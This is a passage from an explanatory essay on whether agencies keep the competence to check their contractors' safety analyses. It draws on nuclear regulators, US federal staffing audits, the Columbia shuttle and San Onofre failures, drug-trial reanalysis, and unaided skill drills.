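Offices that were short of staff borrowed people from elsewhere, hired support contractors, gave existing staff extra duties, or relied more on the contractor's assurance system, which the contractor uses to find and fix its own problems. If that system works well, federal staff can safely check less. But the 2022 review found that the department relied on these systems without enough documented federal assessment to show they were reliable. The Carlsbad office, for example, had five written criteria for judging its contractor's system, but the Board's staff found no documented review that used them.

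The NNSA office for Y-12 and Pantex did have a method for scoring its contractor's system. It gave the system 28 on a scale where 30 was the least effective, and used the score to decide how much extra federal oversight was needed. The Board's staff questioned whether the office had the resources to provide that oversight. According to the review's table, qualified people filled about a third of the facility representative posts at each plant. An office in that position knows it can't trust the contractor's checks, but it may not have enough qualified people to do its own.

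### Compliance and effectiveness

Most of the department's self-assessments that the Board's staff read tested compliance but not effectiveness. An assessor testing compliance might confirm that an office has an annual inspection plan. To test effectiveness, the assessor would have to check whether the plan leads to the right inspections, for instance by looking for contractor problems in areas that nobody had inspected. One self-assessment at Los Alamos was supposed to cover the oversight of software quality, but it established only that the office had written its responsibilities into its procedures.

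Even when reviewers judged effectiveness, they did not always explain how they reached their judgment. In 2021, NNSA reviewers concluded that two headquarters organizations were carrying out their nuclear safety responsibilities effectively, although two of the five areas they examined had not fully met expectations. The Board's staff found no stated threshold to justify that conclusion.

An auditor can confirm that every overseer has a completed qualification card without learning whether any of them would notice a mistake in a contractor's analysis. The most useful evidence on whether the program works would be a comparison of the errors that qualified and unqualified staff catch, but the 2022 review does not include one. The Board's staff suggested that whenever a contractor has a serious safety problem, the department should consider whether weak oversight allowed it to develop. That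 would connect the records to results, but only after something had gone wrong.

Testing effectiveness takes more skill than testing compliance. The department's own guide to assessments, quoted in the review, says that assessors need to be much more competent to do it. An organization that is losing expertise will therefore find it easier to keep up compliance tests, and may go on passing them.

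The Department of Energy's *Report on DOE's, Including NNSA's, Evaluation of Federal Safety Oversight Processes* (2023) defended the existing arrangements as adequate but agreed to develop criteria for judging contractors' assurance systems. According to the report, NNSA field offices typically fill 95% of their allocated posts. This could be consistent with the lower figures in the 2022 review, because budgets and legal caps limit how many posts the agency allocates. NNSA also estimates each year what it would need without those limits. The department told the Board that NNSA reviews staffing risks, including qualifications, three times a year.

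### Los Alamos in 2026

Three years later, the NNSA office at Los Alamos had about 75% of its staff, well below 95%, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week ending May 29. The office expected to lose several more people within months, many of them involved in safety oversight. The 75% was based on a staffing analysis done before the site's pace of work increased, and managers expected the pace to increase further. If the extra work required 20% more staff, for example, the same people would meet only 62.5% of the need. The Board's on-site inspectors were concerned enough to raise the matter with senior managers at both the office and the Board.

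The inspectors also described a small failure in the contractor's own checks. During training on how to inspect container volumes, workers at the plutonium facility found a glovebox holding a 2.84-liter container, above the 2.2-liter limit meant to stop solutions of nuclear material from collecting in one place. The glovebox had been in violation for about two months. Earlier inspections had missed this because they did not count a container of cleaning solution or the volume of an outer container that held smaller vials. The contractor put the infraction in the lowest risk category, but a count of completed inspections during those two months would not have revealed it.

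## What do workforce audits find, and who can carry them out?

A workforce audit covers the whole organization, whereas a qualification record describes one person. The audit identifies which tasks the organization must be able to do, how many people with which skills those tasks need, and which tasks it would struggle to do if someone left. An audit done before a staff cut may still change the decision. After the cut, some of the people who could have explained what was missing will have gone. Britain's nuclear regulator requires an assessment in advance, but the audits that GAO published on US agencies in 2026 mostly came after the agencies had lost staff.

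### Assessing a change in advance

The operator of a British nuclear site must hold a licence, and Licence Condition 36, reproduced in ONR's inspector guide *LC 36*, covers staffing. It requires the operator to provide enough money and people to run the site safely. The operator must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, by classifying the change by its safety significance and documenting why it is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

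Each site assesses organizational changes against a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, staff numbers and skills it needs for nuclear safety. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide that ONR helped develop, explains how to build one. The operator lists its activities and decides which expertise must stay in-house. It then identifies every role in which someone's action, or failure to act, could affect nuclear safety, works out how many competent people each role needs, and compares that with the number it has.

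The baseline should describe a fully capable organization, which needs more people than the minimum crew that could shut a plant down. It should also allow for leave, training and other duties. For example, if the work takes ten full-time engineers and each is available 80% of the time, the site needs 12.5 engineers, which rounds up to 13 posts.

The expertise kept in-house includes the intelligent customer role and the "design authority", meaning the people who understand the plant's design and the limits it must stay within. Contractors who work as part of the operator's own organization can fill some of these posts, but the guide advises operators to watch the ratio of employees to contractors and to show that enough employees remain to sustain both functions.

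Deciding how many people are enough is harder. According to the guide, an established site can argue from experience, using evidence such as its overtime and maintenance backlogs at a given staffing level. That works fairly well for maintenance, where unfinished repairs are easy to see, but badly for checking, because reviewers who have stopped asking hard questions will have no backlog. ONR tells its inspectors to consider whether the baseline justifies the organization's size or is merely based on the assumption that the existing structure is adequate.

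An operator could also get around the rule by splitting a large change into small ones, a practice ONR calls "salami slicing". A site that cuts two of its 12 structural engineers every year for four years loses two-thirds of them, though each cut might look minor. Inspectors therefore check whether the operator considers the combined effect of related changes.

### What inspectors look for

Inspectors test whether an operator is an intelligent customer by choosing some contracted work and asking about it. ONR suggests that the operator should be able to explain how it knew it needed outside expertise, how it wrote the specification, how it judged the technical quality of the bids, why it chose that contractor and how it decided that the finished work was good enough. The operator should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety arguments to the regulator.

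These questions are much closer to a direct test than a staffing ratio is. If an inspector asked the agency with the water tank how it had satisfied itself about the beam, a good engineer would soon mention the joints, while a reviewer who had only compared 120 with 165 would have little to add. But the inspector has to know enough to notice what is missing from the answer, and an operator could prepare its best people for the interview.

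Inspectors also look for poor work by contractors and ask whether the operator identified it. This is useful evidence of whether the operator catches errors, but it covers only errors that somebody eventually found.

ONR also lists less direct warning signs: persistent staff shortages, people who stay for long periods in posts they aren't qualified for, headcount cuts that don't match the work, planned improvements without resources, and delayed maintenance. It treats these as possible signs that an operator can't or won't pay for safety, but tells inspectors to check for other causes, such as a technical problem or a shortage of qualified people to hire.

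### The industry's indicators

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives 20 examples of leading indicators and 18 of lagging ones. The leading indicators include vacancies, the proportion of in-house staff to contractors, the share of posts held by a qualified person, roles that only one person can fill, and staff with less than a year or two in their role. The lagging ones include safety incidents, overdue safety actions, late work, unsatisfactory work and missed training.

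The guide oddly counts overtime and staff turnover as lagging indicators, though both can rise long before a loss of competence causes any harm. Nearly all of the 38 indicators are proxies. Even the amount of rework or unsatisfactory work depends on someone recognizing bad work. A customer that is losing its competence will reject less of what its contractors deliver, so this indicator can improve as the organization gets worse. The number of vulnerabilities a site has identified has a similar problem, since it rises when managers look harder.

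The indicators are more informative when managers read them together for each post. In an example in the guide, all eight types of post have at least as many people as the baseline requires, so the vacancy rate is zero, but three still need immediate action. The safety manager and a senior engineer are about to retire, and another engineer has skills that nobody else has, with no successor ready. Some operators review their baselines this way every quarter. The guide adds that if the same vulnerability stays open for a long time, the baseline may be wrong.

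### Scoring the knowledge at risk

An organization with hundreds of posts has to decide which to deal with first. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that runs nuclear plants, developed a method that scores each post from 1 to 5 on two scales: how soon the holder is likely to retire, and how hard the holder would be to replace. A post gets a 5 on the first scale if the holder is due to retire this year or next, and a 5 on the second if it depends on critical knowledge that nobody has written down and that a successor would need years to acquire. The two scores are then multiplied, and a post that scores 20 or more out of 25 needs a replacement plan immediately.

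The table applies this to three invented employees of the agency with the water tank. The last column shows what happens if the agency offers everyone money to resign. Anyone might then leave within the year, so the first score becomes 5 for all of them.

| Employee | Nearness of retirement | Difficulty of replacement | Score | Score if anyone might resign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 64, who knows how the joints behave | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
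| Clerk, 64, with skills that are easy to hire | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Engineer, 41, the only one who understands the foundations | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The younger engineer gets the same low score as the clerk, which makes sense when retirement is the main way people leave. It would have been a poor guide in 2025, when US agencies encouraged large numbers of employees of all ages to resign. An agency can fix this by scoring the chance of departure for any reason. Even then, the scores are only rough ranks, because a post that scores 4 isn't twice as hard to fill as one that scores 2.

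The second score is also a judgment. A manager who thinks that asking about joints is routine might give the older engineer a 2, which would lower her total to 10 and take her off the urgent list. The people best able to score her knowledge are those who share it, and if there were several of them, losing her wouldn't be a problem. The method is therefore good at ranking risks that managers already recognize, but it can't reveal expertise they don't know they depend on.

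### The Defense Department's missing analysis

The US has at least one rule that resembles Licence Condition 36. By law, the Defense Department may not reduce planned civilian staffing without analyzing the effects on workload, military force structure, lethality, readiness, operational effectiveness, stress on the military force and full costs. The list doesn't include the ability to judge contractors' work, though an analyst could reasonably consider it under readiness or operational effectiveness.

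GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) examined 14 parts of the department that had planned some of the largest cuts for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Officials from 11 of them said they had done the analysis, but only the Missile Defense Agency could document all seven elements. Its evidence on readiness was a memo about a workforce review in which the agency had told officials to identify a 20% reduction. Such a memo can satisfy an auditor without showing that anyone studied the effects of the cut.

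The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees defense contractors, described how it had considered all seven elements but had no documents for four of them. Officials elsewhere said that they assessed the effects together, that the discussions were spread across meetings and emails, or that some elements didn't apply to them. These explanations may be true; the Air Force's planning, for instance, involves many units that each know their own work. But the department had set no reporting requirement, so its leaders couldn't tell whether the analysis was being done.

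In 2025 the department lost about 78,000 civilian employees, roughly 10% of the total, mostly outside its normal planning process. Officials told GAO that the law applied to the deferred resignation programs but not to the hiring freeze. By year's end, 46,229 people had left through those programs, and the department had hired about 59,500 fewer people than usual. An organization can lose as much capability by not replacing people as by encouraging them to leave, so the law did not cover a large part of the loss.

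Officials reported that the cuts had some benefits, such as a better-organized workforce, but also strained capacity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Seek 6,000 Civilian Hires* described one later effort to rebuild. The department agreed with GAO that it should collect lessons from the cuts, which would be easier if it had recorded beforehand what it expected to happen.

### How the damage showed elsewhere

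The Public Buildings Service (PBS), part of the General Services Administration, manages about 8,500 properties for the federal government and hires contractors to build and repair them. According to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026), PBS's staff fell from almost 5,700 in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. Officials said they had done no workforce planning before the reduction. They began analyzing skills gaps only afterwards, and in December 2025 they still didn't know how many more people they needed. PBS had also paused its main tenant survey, so for much of this period it lacked its usual measure of whether service was getting worse.

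The staff losses hurt people outside the agency. One federal tenant wanted to give up unneeded space but couldn't get timely estimates of the renovation costs because the service had fewer cost estimators. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a large construction project that lost its entire team from the service. The contractor had no contact details for any replacements and turned to a team of the inspector general's auditors. The new contracting officer, from another region, couldn't open the contract file.

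In one region, leasing staff fell by 56% while their workload rose by 37%, so each remaining employee had about three times as much to do (1.37 ÷ 0.44). They extended old leases instead of negotiating new ones, and extensions tend to cost the government more. The workload can explain this without a test of the employees' competence, since they may know how to negotiate a good lease but have no time to do it.

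Tenants told GAO that even before 2025 they had experienced unexplained delays and service that varied between regions, and the reorganization was partly meant to make service more consistent. By August 2026 the agency was hiring again, and current and former officials told Government Executive (2026) that the buildings service needed significant hiring to recover.

As the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lost staff, its staffing gaps also became harder to track. FEMA used to set a target for the number of staff in each disaster role. In October 2023, 13 of its 23 groups of disaster staff were less than 70% filled, and by November 2024 nine were. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that FEMA suspended its targets in 2025 and changed how it collected the data, so auditors could no longer compare the gaps with those of earlier years. In fiscal 2025, 4,321 people left, 55% more than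 the year before. In just under 12 months, 58 senior executives left an agency that normally had 95 to 100.

FEMA officials said they had put off workforce planning while they waited for a presidential council to recommend reforms. The delay is understandable, because a plan for the wrong mission would be wasted, but FEMA kept responding to disasters in the meantime and let people go without knowing which of them the new mission would need. In early 2026 it declined to renew the appointments of 152 temporary disaster employees, and by May it was contacting people to offer new appointments. Officials at headquarters and in seven of the ten regions reported a loss of leadership and institutional knowledge. One region said the loss of leaders had not significantly affected it.

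The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had more warning than the others. An assessment it sponsored found gaps in its own skills in March 2022, and GAO recommended in 2023 that it make a plan to close them. OPM still had no such plan by July 2026, when GAO (2026) reported that OPM's headcount had fallen by 35% since December 2024. Of the employees who left, 57% had at least 11 years of service. OPM already had guidance on workforce planning, since it publishes the guide that GAO used to judge FEMA.

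### Who can judge an organization that can't judge itself?

Self-assessment has advantages. Staff know which colleague everyone consults, and they can notice a problem months before an auditor arrives. But leaders may not use what staff know, as happened at FEMA. The agency's program and regional offices analyzed their own needs and recommended keeping about 23,000 employees, according to court filings that GAO cites. The staffing plan that FEMA then submitted to its parent department proposed 11,383. GAO found no sign that the lower number came from an analysis of the agency's work.

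But self-assessment fails when the people doing it lack the same competence they are checking for, or when nobody acts on their findings. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that reports from the division that reviews GSA's own purchasing did not clearly connect scores, findings and recommendations to any requirement to fix the problem. To guard against such failures, the British guide requires challenge from people who are independent of the change, and suggests using non-executive directors and a safety committee with outside members. These reviewers still depend heavily on what the organization tells them.

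Outside auditors can find a lot without technical expertise. GAO didn't need to know how to estimate renovation costs to establish that the buildings service hadn't counted its estimators' work before cutting staff. Most of these audits found that agencies had failed to analyze their workforces, which makes an unnoticed loss of competence more likely, but they didn't test whether the remaining staff could do the work. A technical regulator such as ONR can go further, because its inspectors can question an engineer about a particular safety analysis.

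Technical reviewers have their own weakness, because they often learned the trade in the industry they review. ONR expects operators' baselines to be consistent with an industry guide that it helped develop. This gives inspectors the benefit of the operators' experience, but if the industry has overlooked a way of losing competence, the regulator may have overlooked it too.

All outside reviewers, including assessors working inside AI companies, need access to an organization's records and staff. OPM gave GAO none of the documents it requested, declined to meet its auditors and didn't answer their written questions, although it did comment on a draft. The auditors could still use public data to count departures, but they couldn't establish why OPM had closed offices or what effect it expected the closures to have. The Small Business Administration and the US Agency for International Development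 also didn't provide the data requested for GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which found that the workforce of 22 other agencies had shrunk by more than 11%.

Reviewers also need someone to act on what they find. GSA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations on the buildings service, but all four were still open when GAO listed their status. FEMA's parent department agreed that FEMA needed a strategic plan and a workforce analysis, but said FEMA would start them only once it had a confirmed administrator. GSA's inspector general followed up on four earlier audits and found that the agency had not fully carried out the corrections it promised for two of them. GAO and inspectors general can publish and recommend, but ONR can stop a change, which gives an operator more reason to do its analysis first. However, the British documents describe what should happen, so they can't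 show that British sites have kept more of their expertise.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has technical expertise but can only advise. Its staff did much of the work that exposed the weaknesses in the Energy Department's qualification system. The board should have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but it fell to one in late 2025. In 2026 it reported being denied access.

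The Board and the department had fought over access before. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the Board could see. The department argued that the order clarified responsibilities, that the Board's legal task was to protect the public outside the sites, and that officials needed to discuss decisions privately before making them. The last argument has some force, because engineers may be less frank in a draft that an outside body will read. But early drafts can also best show a reviewer whether federal staff questioned the contractor's work or simply accepted it. In 2019 Congress largely sided with the Board, passing a law that confirmed the Board's role covers workers at the sites and strengthened its right of access.

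The department is legally responsible for safety at its sites whether or not the Board can inspect them. It has its own assessors, but the Board found in a 2022 review that they mostly tested compliance rather than effectiveness. The Board still had some access in May 2026, when its inspectors were reporting on staffing at Los Alamos.

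## Can the organization reproduce its contractor's analysis?

An agency with access to its contractor's files can test an analysis by redoing it. This takes more effort than counting staff or reading qualification cards, but it shows whether the agency's staff can produce an answer at all and, if they can, gives them one to compare with the contractor's. How useful the comparison is depends on how much of the work they redo.

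### What each kind of reproduction can catch

The easiest check is to rerun the contractor's model on the contractor's inputs. For the beam under the water tank, this gives 120 megapascals again. Rerunning the model can reveal a copying mistake or a missing file, but it repeats every assumption in the model. The agency can also keep the model and choose its own inputs. The contractor clamped the ends of the beam. If the agency's engineer lets them rotate instead, the result is 180 megapascals, which is over the limit of 165. An engineer who doesn't think about the ends will leave them clamped and miss the problem.

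An agency that builds its own model is less likely to overlook the end conditions, because it has to choose them. An independent model can also expose mistakes in the contractor's equations or software, but it may still rely on the contractor's measurements. To check those, the agency must start from raw data, such as readings of how far the joints turn under a known load.

| What the agency does | Result for the beam | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
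|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the contractor's model | 120 MPa | Copying mistakes, missing files, misreported results | Wrong inputs, assumptions or equations |
| Reruns the model with its own inputs | 180 MPa, if the engineer questions the joints | Wrong inputs, heavy dependence on one assumption | Wrong equations, software errors |
| Builds an independent model | 180 MPa, if the engineer lets the joints rotate | Wrong equations, software errors | Bad data that both models use |
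| Starts from raw data | Depends on how far the joints turn | Mistakes in selecting or processing data | Faults in how the contractor collected the data |

### Columbia and the Crater model

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a large piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing. Engineers tried during the flight to work out how much damage the foam had done.

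According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, used an equation called Crater. It estimates how deep debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, and L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the strength and density of the tile. Doubling both the length and diameter of the debris doubles the depth if everything else stays the same. The equation gives a depth for debris of any size, including sizes nobody has tested.

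Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. Boeing's larger estimate of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. The Board's own best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as much. The equation was meant for diameters of up to 2 inches, and the analysis used 6. But the foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were all within the permitted ranges, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

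The Boeing engineer who ran Crater was formally trained and certified, but he had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about using it on such a large piece. Boeing had just moved responsibility for this work from California to Houston. He did not consult the more experienced engineers in California, and this was the first flight in which they were not directly involved.

The Crater equation predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which suggested that hot gas could burn through the wing. The team of NASA and contractor engineers assessing the damage discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. Nobody had shown that these reasons were enough to rule out a burn-through after a strike by debris hundreds of times larger.

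The foam had hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. For those, analysts used a similar equation, based on tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the one scenario in which foam hit the panels had an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. In impact tests done for the investigation, foam caused damage ranging from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

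Rerunning the Crater equation would have produced the same alarming number, though a reviewer preparing new inputs might have noticed that the foam was far too big for it. NASA had no independent model ready when it needed one. More detailed structural programs could handle a wider range of debris, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because matching their results to tests would take too long.

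Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification* reproduces the Board's criticism that NASA's managers did not probe the assumptions behind the team's analysis or call in the experienced Crater analysts. The engineers should have given a range of uncertainty with their result, and its absence should have prompted questions.

Part of the weakness went back to 1996, when NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single main contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that experienced engineers then changed jobs, less experienced ones took over monitoring the contract, and NASA came to depend on contractors to identify and solve problems. An advisory panel reviewed the change in November 1996 and found that it had not created unacceptable risks, but the damage to NASA's expertise took longer to become apparent.

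Lost expertise was only part of the problem. NASA's engineers knew they needed pictures of the wing, and engineers and managers made three separate requests for them, but the program's leaders did not pursue the requests. The leaders were worried about the schedule and already believed that foam was harmless, so they might have dismissed a better calculation too.

### Confirmatory analysis at the nuclear regulator

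The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, keeps its own models. Its research office maintains the agency's computer codes and conducts independent analyses, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. In a confirmatory analysis, staff use a code to test a license applicant's calculation. They do this selectively because an application contains far more calculations than they could repeat.

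During the review of NuScale's small reactor, for example, one concern was geysering, in which bursts of steam could make the flow of cooling water unstable. The NRC's research staff used TRACE, the agency's own code, to predict the temperature difference between the rising and descending water. From this they calculated how fast steam would condense and how much flow that would cause, which someone who knew only how to run the code could not have done. They concluded that geysering could cause short pulses of power but would not damage the fuel.

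At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, independent modeling contradicted the supplier's predictions, but only after the equipment had failed. The owner, Southern California Edison, had bought new steam generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In January 2012, a steam generator tube in Unit 3 leaked after about a year of operation. Many other tubes had been vibrating and rubbing together, and eight tubes failed pressure tests. The NRC's inspection report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), concluded that modeling errors had left the design with too little margin to prevent this vibration.

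Edison brought in other manufacturers, including Westinghouse and AREVA, to do their own modeling. Edison concluded that heat and flow conditions were harsher than Mitsubishi had predicted, and that changes in how Mitsubishi made the Unit 3 generators had worsened the vibration. The inspectors agreed with both conclusions, according to an NRC announcement (2012).

Mitsubishi calculated the flow of water and steam with a program called FIT-III, then used the results in a second program, FIVATS, to predict vibration. The NRC found that FIT-III gave the velocity in the wide gaps between tubes, but FIVATS needed the velocity in the narrow gaps, and Mitsubishi had not converted one to the other. The same flow moves faster through a narrower gap, so an unconverted figure is too low. Rerunning both programs with Mitsubishi's files would have repeated the mistake. A reviewer who prepared the FIVATS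 inputs independently could have caught it, but finding errors inside FIT-III would have required a different flow model.

The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff repeatedly questioned FIT-III's results, and whether it was the right tool, before accepting the design. Mitsubishi's own consultants had also raised concerns. Edison had audited Mitsubishi's quality program, imposed extra oversight because of problems with design control, and lifted it in 2006 when those problems seemed solved. A buyer that distrusts a supplier's result but hasn't done its own calculation is in a weak position to reject the design. An independent calculation before installation might have made Edison's doubts more persuasive, though managers could have overruled that too.

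The NRC did not prevent the failure either. Its inspectors had reviewed selected parts of the Unit 2 replacement, but the agency made the adequacy of Mitsubishi's flow model an open issue only after the leak.

Since 2025 the agency has lost many of the people who might do such work. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many subject matter experts, and hired 59. Its workload is also growing. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (September 2026) says the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors and needs to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

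Under a major reorganization announced in February, the NRC (2026) is keeping its research office separate and moving technical training into it. But it also wants the research program to be "right-sized" and to use work by the Energy Department's laboratories. That could give a smaller staff access to better tools, but it could also leave the agency dependent on laboratories that help develop the reactors it reviews.

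Some advanced reactors also use coolants other than ordinary water, so a code that staff have tested only on water-cooled designs could fail in the same way as Crater. NRC's *Review of Advanced Reactor Computer Code Evaluations* shows that the agency was evaluating codes for these reactors by 2021.

Other changes aim to speed up licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposed rule. An NRC official also credited AI with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Shorter reviews may mean that staff have better tools or that they check less. The number of departures isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't show how many of those people could run TRACE. An annual count of confirmatory analyses, including how many of them staff completed themselves,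 would be more informative.

### Reanalyzing drug trials

Drug regulators are unusually able to start from raw data, because every trial produces a record for each patient. Suppose 200 patients receive a drug and 200 a placebo, and 20 of those on the drug stop taking it because of side effects. The company leaves those 20 out and reports that 50% of patients on the drug improved (90 of 180), compared with 40% on placebo (80 of 200). If the 20 who stopped did not improve, including them lowers the drug's rate to 45% (90 of 200) and its advantage from 10 percentage points to five. Rerunning the company's calculation would only give 50% again, but a reviewer with the patient records can see who stopped and why, and try other ways of counting them.

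The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required companies to submit patient-level data, which its statisticians analyze themselves. Journals usually have less data. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, described a commentary in which researchers in Beijing compared published articles on three drugs with the FDA's reviews. The researchers argued that journal reviewers often depend on secondary data that authors and sponsors choose to disclose.

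European regulators have traditionally relied mainly on companies' summaries and study reports for clinical assessments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2022), which coordinates the assessment of medicines for the European Union. When companies did submit data on individual patients, they sent PDF listings, which can hinder analysis, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. Regulators could already request usable data, but companies did not routinely send it.

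In September 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators began a pilot in which companies could volunteer the raw data from their clinical studies. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five procedures, up to December 2023. Of those who answered a survey, 83% saw at least one benefit for assessing medicines. Regulators could answer some of their own questions instead of sending them to the company. Participants thought reanalysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks.

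These are participants' opinions. The EMA (2024) reported that the survey went to 60 people and more than 60% responded, but the published results do not include the number of errors the new analyses caught. The companies also volunteered, and a company with something to hide had little reason to join.

The pilot revealed more about the regulators' own skills. By trying to do the analysis themselves, they learned that their expertise in analyzing trial data was uneven, that their knowledge of data standards was limited, and that they needed more people in biostatistics, statistical programming and modeling how drugs move through and act on the body. Regulators who had always read companies' reports may never have had these skills, so the gap isn't necessarily a decline.

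By November 2024, the pilot had grown to nine procedures. Pink Sheet's *EU Extends Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews* reported that regulators had extended it "until further notice", and EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) described preparations for possible routine use.

The FDA has been under pressure to do more with fewer people. In March 2025 the US health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, though it said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers. That June the FDA announced vouchers that would let selected companies get a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Neither announcement shows whether the agency's statisticians now reanalyze fewer trials. But reviewers may still receive the data and have less time to use it, which no one could tell from a rule requiring companies to submit it.

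### Measuring how much an organization can reproduce

An agency can turn this practice into an indicator by reproducing a random sample of its contractors' analyses each year. Staff should decide in advance how closely the answers must agree, such as within 10%, and work without seeing the contractor's answer. For each analysis, the agency records whether the answers agreed, how long the work took and whether staff needed outside help. It should also record how much of the work staff redid, because rerunning the contractor's files would produce nearly perfect agreement even if staff couldn't do the analysis themselves.

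The table shows invented results for an agency that receives 200 structural calculations a year and builds its own model for 20 of them.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without outside help | 16 | 7 |
| Completed with outside help | 2 | 11 |
| Not completed | 2 | 2 |
| Agreed with the contractor within 10% | 15 | 15 |
| Average staff time for each analysis | 4 days | 9 days |

The reproduction rate was 15 out of 20, or 75%, in both years. But the share of analyses that staff completed without help fell from 80% to 35%, and each analysis took more than twice as long. An agency that published only the reproduction rate would miss the decline.

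Even a sample of 20 is enough to detect a change this large. The 95% confidence interval for the share of work completed without help runs from 58% to 92% in the first year and from 18% to 57% in the fifth. But a fall from 80% to 70% would be a difference of only two analyses, which could easily be chance.

The reproduction rate is also a poor measure of competence because it depends on the contractor's accuracy. If the contractor starts making more mistakes, competent staff will agree with it less often. Someone therefore has to investigate each disagreement and record who was wrong. Placing known errors in some of the analyses would make this easier, since the agency would know the right answer in advance.

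Requiring agreement within 10% may also be too strict or too loose for the decision. If the contractor calculates a stress of 120 megapascals and the agency gets 140, they disagree by 17%, but both results are below the limit of 165. If the contractor gets 160 and the agency 170, they agree within 10%, but only the agency's result is over the limit. So it is worth recording whether both results lead to the same decision.

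A low score does not prove that staff cannot oversee the work. Edison's staff had no model of their own, but they were right to question FIT-III. A falling score is more worrying than a low one, especially if staff used to do the same kind of analysis without help.

### Cost, shared errors and outside help

In the invented example, the work takes 80 staff days in the first year, or about 40% of one engineer's time. Reproducing a large drug trial or a reactor accident analysis would take far more time. The EMA's pilot report suggests simple analyses for every application and deeper ones for those most likely to benefit. That is a sensible way to protect patients, but the results from a year with unusually difficult applications will look like a loss of skill. Reproducing a small random sample as well would avoid this.

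Errors that both models share are harder to deal with, because the results still agree. The equation for Columbia's carbon panels resembled Crater, and engineers had tested both only on small projectiles, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence about the damage from a large piece of foam. Suppose ten of a contractor's 100 analyses are wrong, and the agency's model repeats five of those errors but makes no others. The agency will agree with 95 analyses, including five wrong ones. If its model repeated all ten errors, the reproduction rate would be 100%. Agencies can reduce this risk by using different software and data from the contractor's, and by occasionally testing both models against a physical experiment.

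An agency can also pay someone else to reproduce the analysis, as the EMA did for part of its pilot. The contractor completed the work, but the EMA warned that such arrangements may be less flexible when the scope and timetable are fixed in advance. This is a problem when a result is unexpected, because it usually raises a question the contract doesn't cover. For rare specialties, a second firm may be the only affordable option. But the result measures that firm's competence, so an agency that sends out its whole sample should record that its own staff reproduced nothing.

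## What do drills without the usual help reveal?

When an agency reproduces a contractor's analysis, its staff normally use whatever software and reference material they have, so their results may look good even if they could no longer do the analysis without the software or notice when it was wrong. In an unaided drill, people do a task without the automation or contractor they normally rely on. Researchers have tried versions of this with airline pilots, doctors and programmers. Some studies found weaker skills, and others found no loss.

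### Designing a drill

Suppose the engineers at the agency with the water tank now leave their stress calculations to software. Once a year, the agency takes the software away, gives each engineer drawings of a beam and its joints, and asks for the peak stress by the end of the afternoon.

To measure a decline, the agency needs a baseline from before the engineers began to rely on the software. If they average 60% in the fifth year, they may have fallen from 85%, or they may never have done better. Without a baseline, the agency can still compare engineers who use the software every day with those who rarely do.

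Each drill should use a different beam of about the same difficulty, because people remember answers. The agency should set the passing standard in advance, such as the correct end conditions and a stress within 5% of the right answer. It should record the size of each error as well as who passed. If the average error grows from 1% to 4%, everyone may still pass, but the engineers are getting worse.

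Engineers who know about a drill a week ahead can reread a textbook, so an announced drill partly measures their preparation. That may be acceptable for work that also comes with a week's notice, but a pilot gets no warning before instruments fail.

Drills also give people practice, which helps them but complicates the measurement. If the agency drills the same five engineers every year, their scores may hold up while the other 15 get worse. Drawing a new random sample each time reduces this problem.

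### Pilots without the autopilot

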